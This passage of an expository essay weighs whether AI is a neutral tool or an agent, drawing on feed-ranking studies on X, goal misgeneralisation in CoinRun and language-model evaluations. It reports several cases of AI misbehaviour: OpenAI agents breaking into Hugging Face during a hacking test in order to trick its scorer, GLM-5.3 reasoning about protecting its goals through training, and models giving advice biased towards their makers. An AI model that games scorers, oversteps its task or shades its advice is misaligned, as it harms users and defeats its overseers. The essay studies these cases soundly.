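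The reordering did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. This suggests that a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, though a loss too small to detect among 1,256 people could still cost a large company a lot of money. The hostile posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts in general attracted more than other posts, so a formula that rewards engagement could still spread hostility by favouring politics.

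The evidence about X's feed as a whole is mixed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned active users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, while moving them off it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected affective polarisation or which party people supported.

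The difference probably arose because the ranked feed showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. They kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so they still saw the activists' posts. A chronological feed is therefore a poor guide to what people would see if feeds had never been ranked, because the ranked feed may have influenced which accounts they follow.

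Other studies of the same platform focused more on what people saw than on what they believed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter kept nearly two million active accounts on a chronological feed for comparison and found that its ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) gave people a week of each kind of feed and found that the type of feed changed their behaviour more than it changed their views of the news and the platform.

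Piccardi and colleagues' positive result is compatible with the null results for affective polarisation. They cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, whereas a chronological feed still includes every hostile post from the accounts a person follows. Whether a feed changes attitudes seems to depend more on which posts it favours than on whether it ranks posts at all.

### When changing the user pays

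The experiment on X found that a ranked feed can change whom people follow, but this doesn't show that the software was trying to change them. Changing people can increase a recommender's reward only if the reward covers a period long enough to include the effects of the change.

Suppose that a user watches gardening videos for 10 minutes a day. She would watch only 6 minutes of angry political clips at first, but after five days of them she would get into the habit and watch 20. A system that tries to get the most viewing out of each day on its own will always show her gardening. A system that tries to get the most out of 30 days can do better:

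gardening every day: 30 × 10 = 300 minutes

clips every day: (5 × 6) + (25 × 20) = 530 minutes

Over seven days the two plans tie at 70 minutes, and over any longer period the clips yield more. The second system only has to find, by trying different sequences on many people, that some dull days at the start lead to better ones later. It doesn't need a concept of manipulation or information about politics.

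In 2022, Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, and three colleagues used simulated users to show that a recommender trained to increase engagement over a long period could learn to shift users' preferences. They also proposed predicting such shifts before a company releases a system and penalising the ones that people would not want. Deciding which shifts are unwanted is the hard part. A music service that gradually leads somebody from pop songs to opera changes her preferences just as the angry clips do, but she may be grateful for the change.

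A simulation can show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it, but not how far real people's tastes would move, because the simulation's programmers wrote the rule by which the simulated tastes change. If they had made those tastes fixed, the same recommender would have had no incentive to try to change them.

X's published formula is closer to the system that treats each day separately. It scores one post at a time by adding up predicted reactions, and none of the weights Antipov lists is for what the user will enjoy next month. The formula could still change her tastes, but only as a side effect, as a shop selling mostly sweets might change a child's.

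The company, rather than the formula, may take the longer view. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare versions of their ranking on real users and keep the ones that bring people back. Suppose engineers try a hundred sets of weights over a year and keep whichever produces the most visits three months later. If one set works by making people fond of angry clips, the engineers could choose it without knowing why it won. The company and its software would then together create pressure to change users, even though neither the formula nor any engineer aimed at changing them. No experiment described here shows that this has happened on a real platform.

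### Design, content and the law

Regulators can ask a company to reveal how its feed works or to change it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms both to explain the main factors in their recommendations and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. In December 2025, the EU fined X 120 million euros, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* attributes the fine to a lack of transparency. The EU did not fine X for what its ranking formula aims at.

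Heise also suggests that X may have published its code partly to answer such complaints. Without the published code, nobody outside the company could have worked out the scores for the columnist and the pear tree. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people could run parts of the ranking system themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But Slashdot readers objected that they could not check whether X was running the code it had released. Heise points out that X has not said which users' reactions it trained the model on, or over what period. According to Narayanan, the effects also depend on how users and the software respond to each other over time, which only research on real users can reveal.

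In the United States, families and school districts have sued social media companies, claiming that features such as endless scrolling, videos that start by themselves and frequent notifications make the apps addictive. The companies deny this. They also argue that complaints about a feed are really complaints about what other people have posted in it, and a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

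Endless scrolling is fairly easy to separate from content, because it works the same way whatever the page contains. The ranking formula is harder to separate. Its weight for replies looks like a matter of design, because X chose it and it applies to every post regardless of subject. But a high weight for replies does harm only if the posts that get replies are harmful, and users write those posts.

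Both sides can use Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The researchers changed people's feelings by moving posts up or down and wrote none of the hostile posts themselves, which supports the view that a company is responsible for the order it chooses. A company could answer that the order had an effect only because of what the posts said. Both statements are true, and a court would still have to decide whether ordering other people's words counts as designing a product or as publishing.

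## Trained AI systems and goals that nobody wrote in

X's staff can edit the weights in their ranking formula by hand, but not what Phoenix has learned from users' reactions. A missile's engineers wrote its rule, "turn towards the heat", and could identify the parts that carry it out. Engineers make a trained network by writing a way to score behaviour and using a training program to search for behaviour that scores well.

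In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training programs to play games, the search goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a network that takes in a picture of the game and gives out a probability for each possible move. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of internal settings, which begin at random values.
2. The network plays, and the software records a reward whenever something happens that the engineers want.
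3. A training program adjusts the settings slightly, so that moves that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
4. After millions of moves, the engineers stop the training and keep the network as it is.

Training uses the reward in the third step. The finished network can play without it and need not contain any description of what earned it. Two sets of settings that would produce the same moves in every training game earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. They may still behave quite differently in a game that the engineers never tried.

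### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun to study how well AI players cope with levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

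Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Once the agent was good at reaching the end of the level, they put the coin in random places instead. The agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in new surroundings keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

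Three possible goals had produced the same behaviour throughout training. Changing the levels separated them.

| Possible goal | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin somewhere else | End wall that the character can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Runs right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
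| Keep moving right | Runs right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs on through the wall |

The agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it reached one. Training had also produced a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. The same reward had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, the wall in the critic and the rightward direction in the agent.

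Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a trained agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50 per cent, presumably because many coins lay on its path. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's behaviour after missing a coin is better evidence. It stood jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it, while an agent trained by a different method, ACE, went back for the coin.

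A sceptic could say that "keep moving right" is a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues tried to settle such doubts by applying the agent-or-device calculation to paths through a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent had produced a path leading reliably to the goal's old position, the same as for a path leading to its new position. For a memorised route that failed when the starting point changed, the probability was only 0.07. A system can therefore count as an agent under this calculation even if it aims for the wrong place. But they did not run the calculation on CoinRun itself, where "move right and jump over things" is a fairly short rule.

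In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. In a third game, only opening chests earned a reward, but each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

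More varied training prevents much of the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels made the CoinRun agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the original result and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for a coin anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they already suspected what the agent had learned. In a more complicated task, there may be many such features, and nobody may think of the important one.

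### A goal without an owner

This failure differs from that of a feed that rewards replies as a proxy for enjoyment, because Langosco and colleagues rewarded exactly what they wanted. X could try to correct a bad proxy by changing its formula, but the CoinRun formula was already right. An investigator who read it would have concluded that the agent's goal was the coin.

The missile also follows heat rather than the target itself, but its builders chose heat, and an investigator could learn this from their drawings. Nobody chose to make the agent go right, and the only way to discover its goal was to move the coin and watch what the agent did. An engineer might test a missile the same way, by moving a lamp in front of it, if its plans had been lost.

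Running right isn't a derived purpose either, because nobody gave it to the CoinRun agent. Nor is it the agent's own purpose in Jonas's sense, because nothing goes badly for the agent if it falls into a pit halfway along, whereas the patient who spills his water goes thirsty. The agent's behaviour has a goal only in the narrow sense.

Dretske thought an artefact that learned could acquire functions no engineer had assigned. The CoinRun agent did learn, but its history doesn't settle which function it acquired, because whenever it was rewarded, it had reached both the coin and the far right. The history of the word "glug" in Dennett's example is just as ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

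### Language models that do less than they can

People usually give a language model, a network trained to produce text, its goal in words. Researchers can then compare the stated goal with what the model does, but a poor result may only mean that the task was too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

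goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to work out the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's own towers average 16.5. The model's gain over random blocks is 1.5 centimetres and the simulation's is 2, so the model scores 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated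 ones.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In another task, the models had to divide up to five blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the models built the towers one move at a time, while the software replaced a fifth of their moves with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

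Most models did not fully use their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but it built its towers without doing so, and they were worse than they needed to be. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

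Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on the first task when instructed to "really go for it", and worse when the instructions suggested that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability would have allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. But it covers only how strongly they pursue the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model pursuing those goals would stop taking measurements early. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursued the stated goal weakly or that it was strongly pursuing another one. The eight models are also long out of date, and the study excluded models that reason at length before acting,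 because they often made up the results of their own moves.

### A wrong map or a wrong goal

Levine's pizza drone could have had a bad goal or a bad map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to tell these apart by looking for the map inside a language model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a plan of a small maze drawn in text characters and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In every run where a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through.

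The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it nearer to the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in a game. If so, it resembled Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent, though nobody had rewarded it for finding keys in these mazes.

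To find the map, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. It identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. The decoded map usually showed the model's position and the goal within a square or two of the right place, but it lacked many walls. The researchers then checked whether each move would have been a good one if this map had been accurate. On average, 82.5 per cent would have been. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, so many apparent mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map of the walls.

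That interpretation needs caution. Averaged over the five maze sizes, about 87 per cent of moves were right for the real maze, so the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map supposedly inside the model did. Changing the internal numbers at a single layer of the model also did not change its moves. The small network may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use. The map marks the goal square, but that doesn't show that the model is trying to get there.

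Newer models often write out their reasoning, which gives researchers another kind of evidence. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will influence future models, and seems to think that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers wanted. In a more troubling case from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the reason the agents most often gave for joining in was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, says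 that much of the analysis of what the agents wrote had to be left to "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Whether ranking options is valuing them

A system can learn a goal that nobody gave it without thereby acquiring a moral value. In 2020, however, van de Poel argued that AI systems can be laden with moral values, according to Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*

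Training makes it easier for the values that van de Poel and Kroes call intended, embodied and realised to differ. Suppose a hospital trains a program to put the sickest patients first, and in all the training records the sickest patients arrived by ambulance. The program might learn to favour patients who arrive by ambulance. The hospital intended fair treatment of the sick, but the program would not embody it, because it would put a dying man at the back of the queue if his wife had driven him in. At a hospital where every very sick patient did come by ambulance, the intended value would still be realised, by luck. Engineers can calculate from drawings how high a sea a dike will hold back, but the hospital would have to test its program on patients who arrived by car to find the fault.

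According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, van de Poel holds that a value nobody intended doesn't count against the neutrality thesis. They leave that dispute aside and attack the thesis with Pitt's own definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action. They take this to mean that someone who holds a value ranks the available options and is moved to act on the ranking. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent ranks options and acts to bring about what it ranks highest, as AlphaGo does when it plays to win. They conclude that an agent that acts in this way to bring about a morally better state of the world has a moral value embedded in it.

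Swoboda and Lauwaert also say that an agent needs an internal model of right and wrong that affects its choices. They agree with the philosopher James Moor that honesty isn't embedded in a cash machine, even though it shows customers their correct balances, because it contains no representation of honesty. They don't claim that an agent must be conscious or equal to a human being.

Their evidence comes from 134 text games in which the player reads about a scene and chooses what to do next. Pan and colleagues, who assembled the games, had labelled the actions for killing, stealing, deception and ten other categories of wrongdoing. They gave some agents an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on ordinary people's moral judgements, which scores how immoral each action is. The software then makes the agent less likely to choose actions with high scores. Suppose that shooting a villain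 would earn 10 points and tripping him would earn 8. An agent without a conscience shoots him. If the conscience gives shooting a score of 2 and tripping a score of 0, and the software subtracts 2 points for each unit, shooting is worth only 6 points and the agent trips him.

Agents with the conscience behaved better in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the judgements used in training may not have clearly marked white lies as wrong. When Pan and colleagues instructed the language model GPT-4 to play as a good person would, it did better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. It behaved best when they also told it not to care about the games' achievements, some of which reward cruelty. So designers can make an agent's choices less harmful overall by using a part that represents wrongdoing.

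It is much less clear that the agent endorses anything. The CoinRun agent also ranks its moves and acts on the ranking, and it consistently prefers being further to the right. It meets both parts of Swoboda and Lauwaert's reading of Pitt, but it would be odd to say that it endorses the right-hand side of the screen. Giving the ranking moral content doesn't make it an endorsement. If a programmer changed the subtraction in the artificial conscience to an addition, the agent would seek out the most cruel action available, using the same representation of wrongdoing. Swoboda and Lauwaert could answer that this would be a different agent with different values. But a person who endorses honesty can usually say something in its favour, and would normally see a reason to resist if someone tried to make her a liar. The text-game results give no evidence that these agents could do either.

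Their argument also relies on two standards that give different answers. When they discuss the cash machine, they say that reliable honesty isn't enough for a machine to embody honesty unless it also has a representation of honesty. Later they say that a system is not value-free if we can reasonably predict that its output will agree with a moral value. By that standard the cash machine does embody honesty, and AI is no more of a problem for neutrality than a sea dike. If they keep the stricter standard, Pitt can reply that the agent represents other people's endorsements, because the judgements in the artificial conscience came from human beings who endorsed them.

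GLM-5.3 is a better candidate, because it sometimes considers what kind of agent it wants to be and takes this into account when it acts. That looks more like endorsing a goal than just having one. But Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from attempts to win rewards during training, and the sentences about wanting to be a certain kind of agent may only be a way to win them.

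In a 2017 post for IEET, Danaher thought the neutrality thesis would become much less attractive "if technology itself has agency", meaning that it develops its own preferences and values and acts on them. He wrote that we were almost at that point, but not quite. The CoinRun agent shows that having preferences and having values are separate requirements. Nobody gave it its preference for moving to the right, and it acts on that preference, but the preference is not a moral value. A machine could therefore have much of the agency Danaher describes and still be as morally neutral as a knife.

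### Models that go easy on their makers

A tool can also fail to be neutral between the person who uses it and the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether language models treat scandals about their own makers more gently than other scandals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models they tested, states in its published documents that "the technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application".

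Finke and Casper collected 206 news stories that reflected badly on seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The requests took 25 forms, such as asking whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models then marked the answers from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written them. Finke and Casper publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before running the test, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

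A model's lenient ratings of its maker don't by themselves show partiality, because some companies have milder scandals and some models rate every company leniently. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher scores being gentler, a company's own models give stories about it an average of 0.55 and stories about other companies 0.50, while other companies' models give the same two groups 0.45 and 0.50. The company's models are 0.05 gentler on its stories than on the rest, and the other models are 0.05 harsher. The company's *partiality* is the difference between the two, 0.10.

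| Company | Partiality | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for the top four companies are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects are modest. On the five-point marking scale, the effect is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper think such figures make the problem look smaller than it is, since a model with a partiality near 1 would be too obviously biased for anyone to use. A small bias can also matter a great deal when the same model answers millions of people, none of whom could detect it from their own conversations.

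The most partial answers are easier to recognise. Grok 4.3, xAI's model, read a blog post about how Grok had looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked how the reader should change her dealings with xAI, it said she didn't need to change anything and praised the company's openness and speed. Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a bill, and advised keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper picked these examples because they were unusually favourable, so they aren't typical.

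At all four companies with a measurable effect, the newest model was the least partial. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models flagged the story as possibly invented to test them, generally because it concerned events after their training ended. This could also have increased the measured partiality, if the models treated real stories about Anthropic as fake. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on relatively few stories.

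The study shows that a tool can serve its maker while appearing to serve only its user. Someone who asks whether to keep a subscription wants advice that is good for her, and an answer biased towards the seller is worse advice. A heat-seeking missile, by contrast, tracks its target the same way whether or not the target belongs to the manufacturer. Some older products also favour their makers, such as printers that reject other firms' ink, but their owners usually find out.

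Serving a company's interests is not the same as carrying out its purpose, however, and Finke and Casper could not tell why the partiality arose. They consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

- **The company intended it.** Anthropic's published principles tell Claude to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through its own actions. Separately, xAI's head of engineering said in 2025 that Grok's instructions had been changed to screen out sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.
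- **It is a side effect of training.** A company might train a model partly on its employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company.
- **The model developed the goal itself.** A model that knows who made it might treat its maker's good name as useful for its own survival or influence.

Only the last would be a goal that nobody wrote in, and the study offers no direct evidence for it. Researchers could learn more by telling a model that a different company had made it. If the model then favoured the new company, the tilt would depend on which company it identified as its maker. If it still favoured its real maker, a more likely cause would be favourable writing about that company. Neither result would show whether anyone at the company had wanted the tilt, which would need evidence from the company's own records.

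## "Just a tool": three claims in one phrase

DeepSeek's statement that technology is neutral is one way of saying that AI is just a tool. People use that phrase to make at least three claims:

- **A description:** AI systems have no agency, so they don't act on their own account.
- **A recommendation:** companies should build AI systems as tools, and people should use them as tools.
- **A claim about responsibility:** only people answer for what AI systems do.

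A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. An opponent of face recognition may agree that the software has no agency and still want nobody to build or use it. Someone who thinks engineers could build machines with their own aims may urge them to build tools instead, and that advice would be pointless if AI could only ever be a tool. A dog has goals that its owner never gave it, but the owner has to pay when it bites a postman. People could likewise be responsible for AI systems that were agents in every sense.

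### Harari's agent and Margaryan's tool

The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI is "not a tool, it is an agent", because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. He warned that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. She argues that an agent plans ahead (forethought), acts on its intentions (intentionality), adjusts its own conduct (self-reactiveness) and examines its own thinking (self-reflexivity), and that machines cannot currently do these things.

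Her list closely follows the psychologist Albert Bandura's description of human agency, so it naturally fits human beings best. Harari's standard is much lower. AlphaGo decides on moves that nobody taught it, which may be enough for Harari, but it doesn't reflect on whether winning at Go is worthwhile. Both of them could be right about AlphaGo. Harari's warning doesn't depend on his choice of word, because a system could take decisions away from people without examining its own thinking.

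In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) tries to keep these meanings apart. She reserves "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting, and uses "agenticness" for how far a system has the features that engineers associate with agents. To count as an agent in the engineering sense, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and track the state of its surroundings across interactions.

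The table applies each writer's standard to three machines. The entries follow from those standards, and none of the three writers discusses the missile.

| Standard | Heat-seeking missile | Chatbot that answers a single question | Software that works on a job for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari: makes decisions and invents ideas by itself | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Bent: affects its surroundings, plans and keeps track | No, because it only reacts | No | Yes |
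| Margaryan: plans, intends, adjusts and reflects | No | No | No, in her view |

The missile meets none of the three requirements, although its behaviour is goal-directed. So even for engineers, being an agent takes more than having a goal in Tegmark's narrow sense.

Software that works for days makes the last entry in the table harder to defend. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days and involved coordinated actions by hundreds of agents. Nobody can keep up a complicated attack for that long without planning ahead and changing the plan when something fails. GLM-5.3's occasional reasoning about its own training also at least resembles reflection. Margaryan could reply that none of this is real forethought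 or reflection because there is nobody there to do it. But then what machines lack is something like consciousness, or having something at stake as Jonas's patient does, and she can't show that they lack it by listing things they fail to do.

### The robot painter

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, a 2025 essay in *Contemporary Aesthetics*, Holtgrave defends the tool view differently. He grants that we can describe AI as an agent of some kind, but asks what the description adds when a human agent is already involved.

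Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that carries out her orders. At first the results often surprise her, but with practice she learns which commands produce which lines, and she comes to use the robot as she would a brush. Visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the picture, but he thinks they say so only because they don't know how to use it. If a man burns his hair trying to dry it with a toaster, we learn nothing by saying that the toaster had a goal of its own.

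Holtgrave expects two objections. One is that nobody fully understands what happens inside an AI system. He answers that photographers learn to get the pictures they want without knowing the physics of a camera. The other is that an AI system can give different answers to the same request. He answers that a person who throws dice intends a random result, and the dice don't become a second agent by producing it.

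These are good answers for someone who uses an AI system to make pictures, tries again when the result is wrong and keeps the one she likes. They are less convincing for a job that runs overnight. If OpenAI's staff had known their agents well enough to predict the attack, they could have built stronger barriers, but the agents would still have chosen the steps. Knowing what people will do doesn't generally make them tools. For example, a head chef's cooks aren't tools just because she knows exactly how each of them will season the soup.

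Holtgrave accepts that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool, and that an AI program might be too. So "tool" and "agent", the words in Harari's slogan, are not opposites. We call something a tool because of what it is for and an agent because of how it behaves, so a company can sell an agent as a tool for booking flights.

### Intelligent tools and normal technology

Josiah Ober, who studies ancient Greek political thought, and the philosopher John Tasioulas recommend in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024) that people develop and use AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help individuals and communities to flourish. They take the phrase from Dennett, who said that AI systems should be "intelligent tools, not colleagues", and add that AI should not be a friend, lover or fellow citizen either. At work, such tools would mainly extend valuable human abilities instead of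 replacing them. Ober and Tasioulas also propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would forbid AI systems to make some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal them.

Ober and Tasioulas also believe that AI is in fact a tool, since they say that no existing AI system shares human nature and that none is likely to in the foreseeable future. But their recommendation to treat it as a tool includes a warning about being wrong. Aristotle thought that some human beings were slaves by nature. Ober explains in *Ethics in AI with Aristotle* that Aristotle considered these people intelligent but unable to reason about their own good, and so thought that others should treat them as "animate tools". Ober and Tasioulas call his defence of slavery profoundly mistaken and take it as a reason not to create artificial beings with a moral standing comparable to ours. The advice to treat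 AI as a tool is therefore safe only as long as using an AI system doesn't wrong it. A company that accidentally built a system that could be wronged in this way could repeat Aristotle's mistake by following the advice.

Arvind Narayanan, who analysed Twitter's ranking formula, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a similar recommendation with much less philosophy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They present the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about the near future and a prescription for how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and don't think this requires drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it, and expect many jobs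 to turn into supervising AI.

The attack on Hugging Face poses a difficulty for this view because OpenAI's agents used power that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary precautions would have prevented it. The state of California similarly blames a flawed testing environment and poor oversight rather than some mysterious property of AI. If that is right, the attack is evidence that AI can be controlled and that a leading company did not control it.

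### Tool AI

An older exchange concerned whether developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building only tools. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the risks of very capable AI, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In his scheme, both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user a clear summary of it, including its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it.

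Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that writing the summary is much harder than it sounds. A driver can check a route because she knows what a fast route is and can see where it goes. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of effects, and the software would have to choose which to mention. Choosing well would require knowing what people care about, which is much of the difficulty in building a safe agent. The summary also affects what people do next, so a system that only displays plans still influences the world.

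Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that agents would replace tools anyway. The first is that agents are faster. If a job takes 200 steps and software needs ten seconds for each, an agent finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking every step, the job takes over seven hours, so a firm that insists on checking will lose business to one that doesn't. The second reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. A system that can decide to measure a block again, run an experiment or look something up will usually find out more than one that waits for people to bring it data.

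In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested instead that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or testing a design. People could have all the abilities of a superintelligent agent without building a single system that pursues long-term goals in the world. Some services might be agents, but they would work on jobs with a definite end.

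Gwern was right that the market would move toward agents, which companies now sell widely. Karnofsky was right that a useful tool was possible, since the first popular chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But developers turned the same kind of model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out what it writes. So a model that only displays its plans is safe in the way Karnofsky described only if no one with access to it adds that connection.

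Many agents still ask for permission before a risky step, which makes them a little like Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky's objection applies here, because someone who can't follow the plan may approve it anyway. People usually give an agent one job at a time, which fits Drexler's picture. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a limited job, a hacking test. Limiting the task didn't limit how they carried it out, as in the Future of Life Institute's example of the closed bridges.

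This doesn't make a world of agents inevitable, because Gwern's argument is about costs, and laws can change costs. If a firm had to pay for all the harm its agent did, seven hours of checking might be cheaper than risking that harm.

### Two ways to excuse a company

The philosopher James Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, objects that the word "tool" suggests something morally neutral and under the user's control, so when something goes wrong, people look for misuse and forget to ask about the companies that designed and sold the system. He supports this with an experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, in which people read about crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a beast tended to suggest policing and punishment, while those who read that it was a plague were more likely to suggest social reform. Only 2 per cent mentioned the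 metaphor when they explained their answers. The experiment didn't test the word "tool", though, and similar experiments by Gerard Steen and colleagues in 2014 did not find the effect.

Calling an AI system an agent can also excuse the company behind it. Garvey complains that saying a system has "gone rogue" draws attention away from the company's choices. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that firms have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, since the blame may then fall on the models. They see agency as a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to things, when they treat them as accountable, rather than as something inside a machine that researchers could measure.

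If agency consists in being treated as an agent, a company can make its model an agent by convincing everyone that it is one, and nobody can say that the public is mistaken. This consequence is uncomfortable, but Timaite and Castelle can reply that it is why companies should not decide the matter alone. They suggest that regulators should have a say in which models count as agents.

Calling an AI a neutral tool or an agent doesn't by itself excuse the company behind it. A knife's neutrality doesn't protect its maker when the handle snaps, and an employer may have to pay for damage an employee does at work, even though the employee is an agent.

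### The responsibility gap

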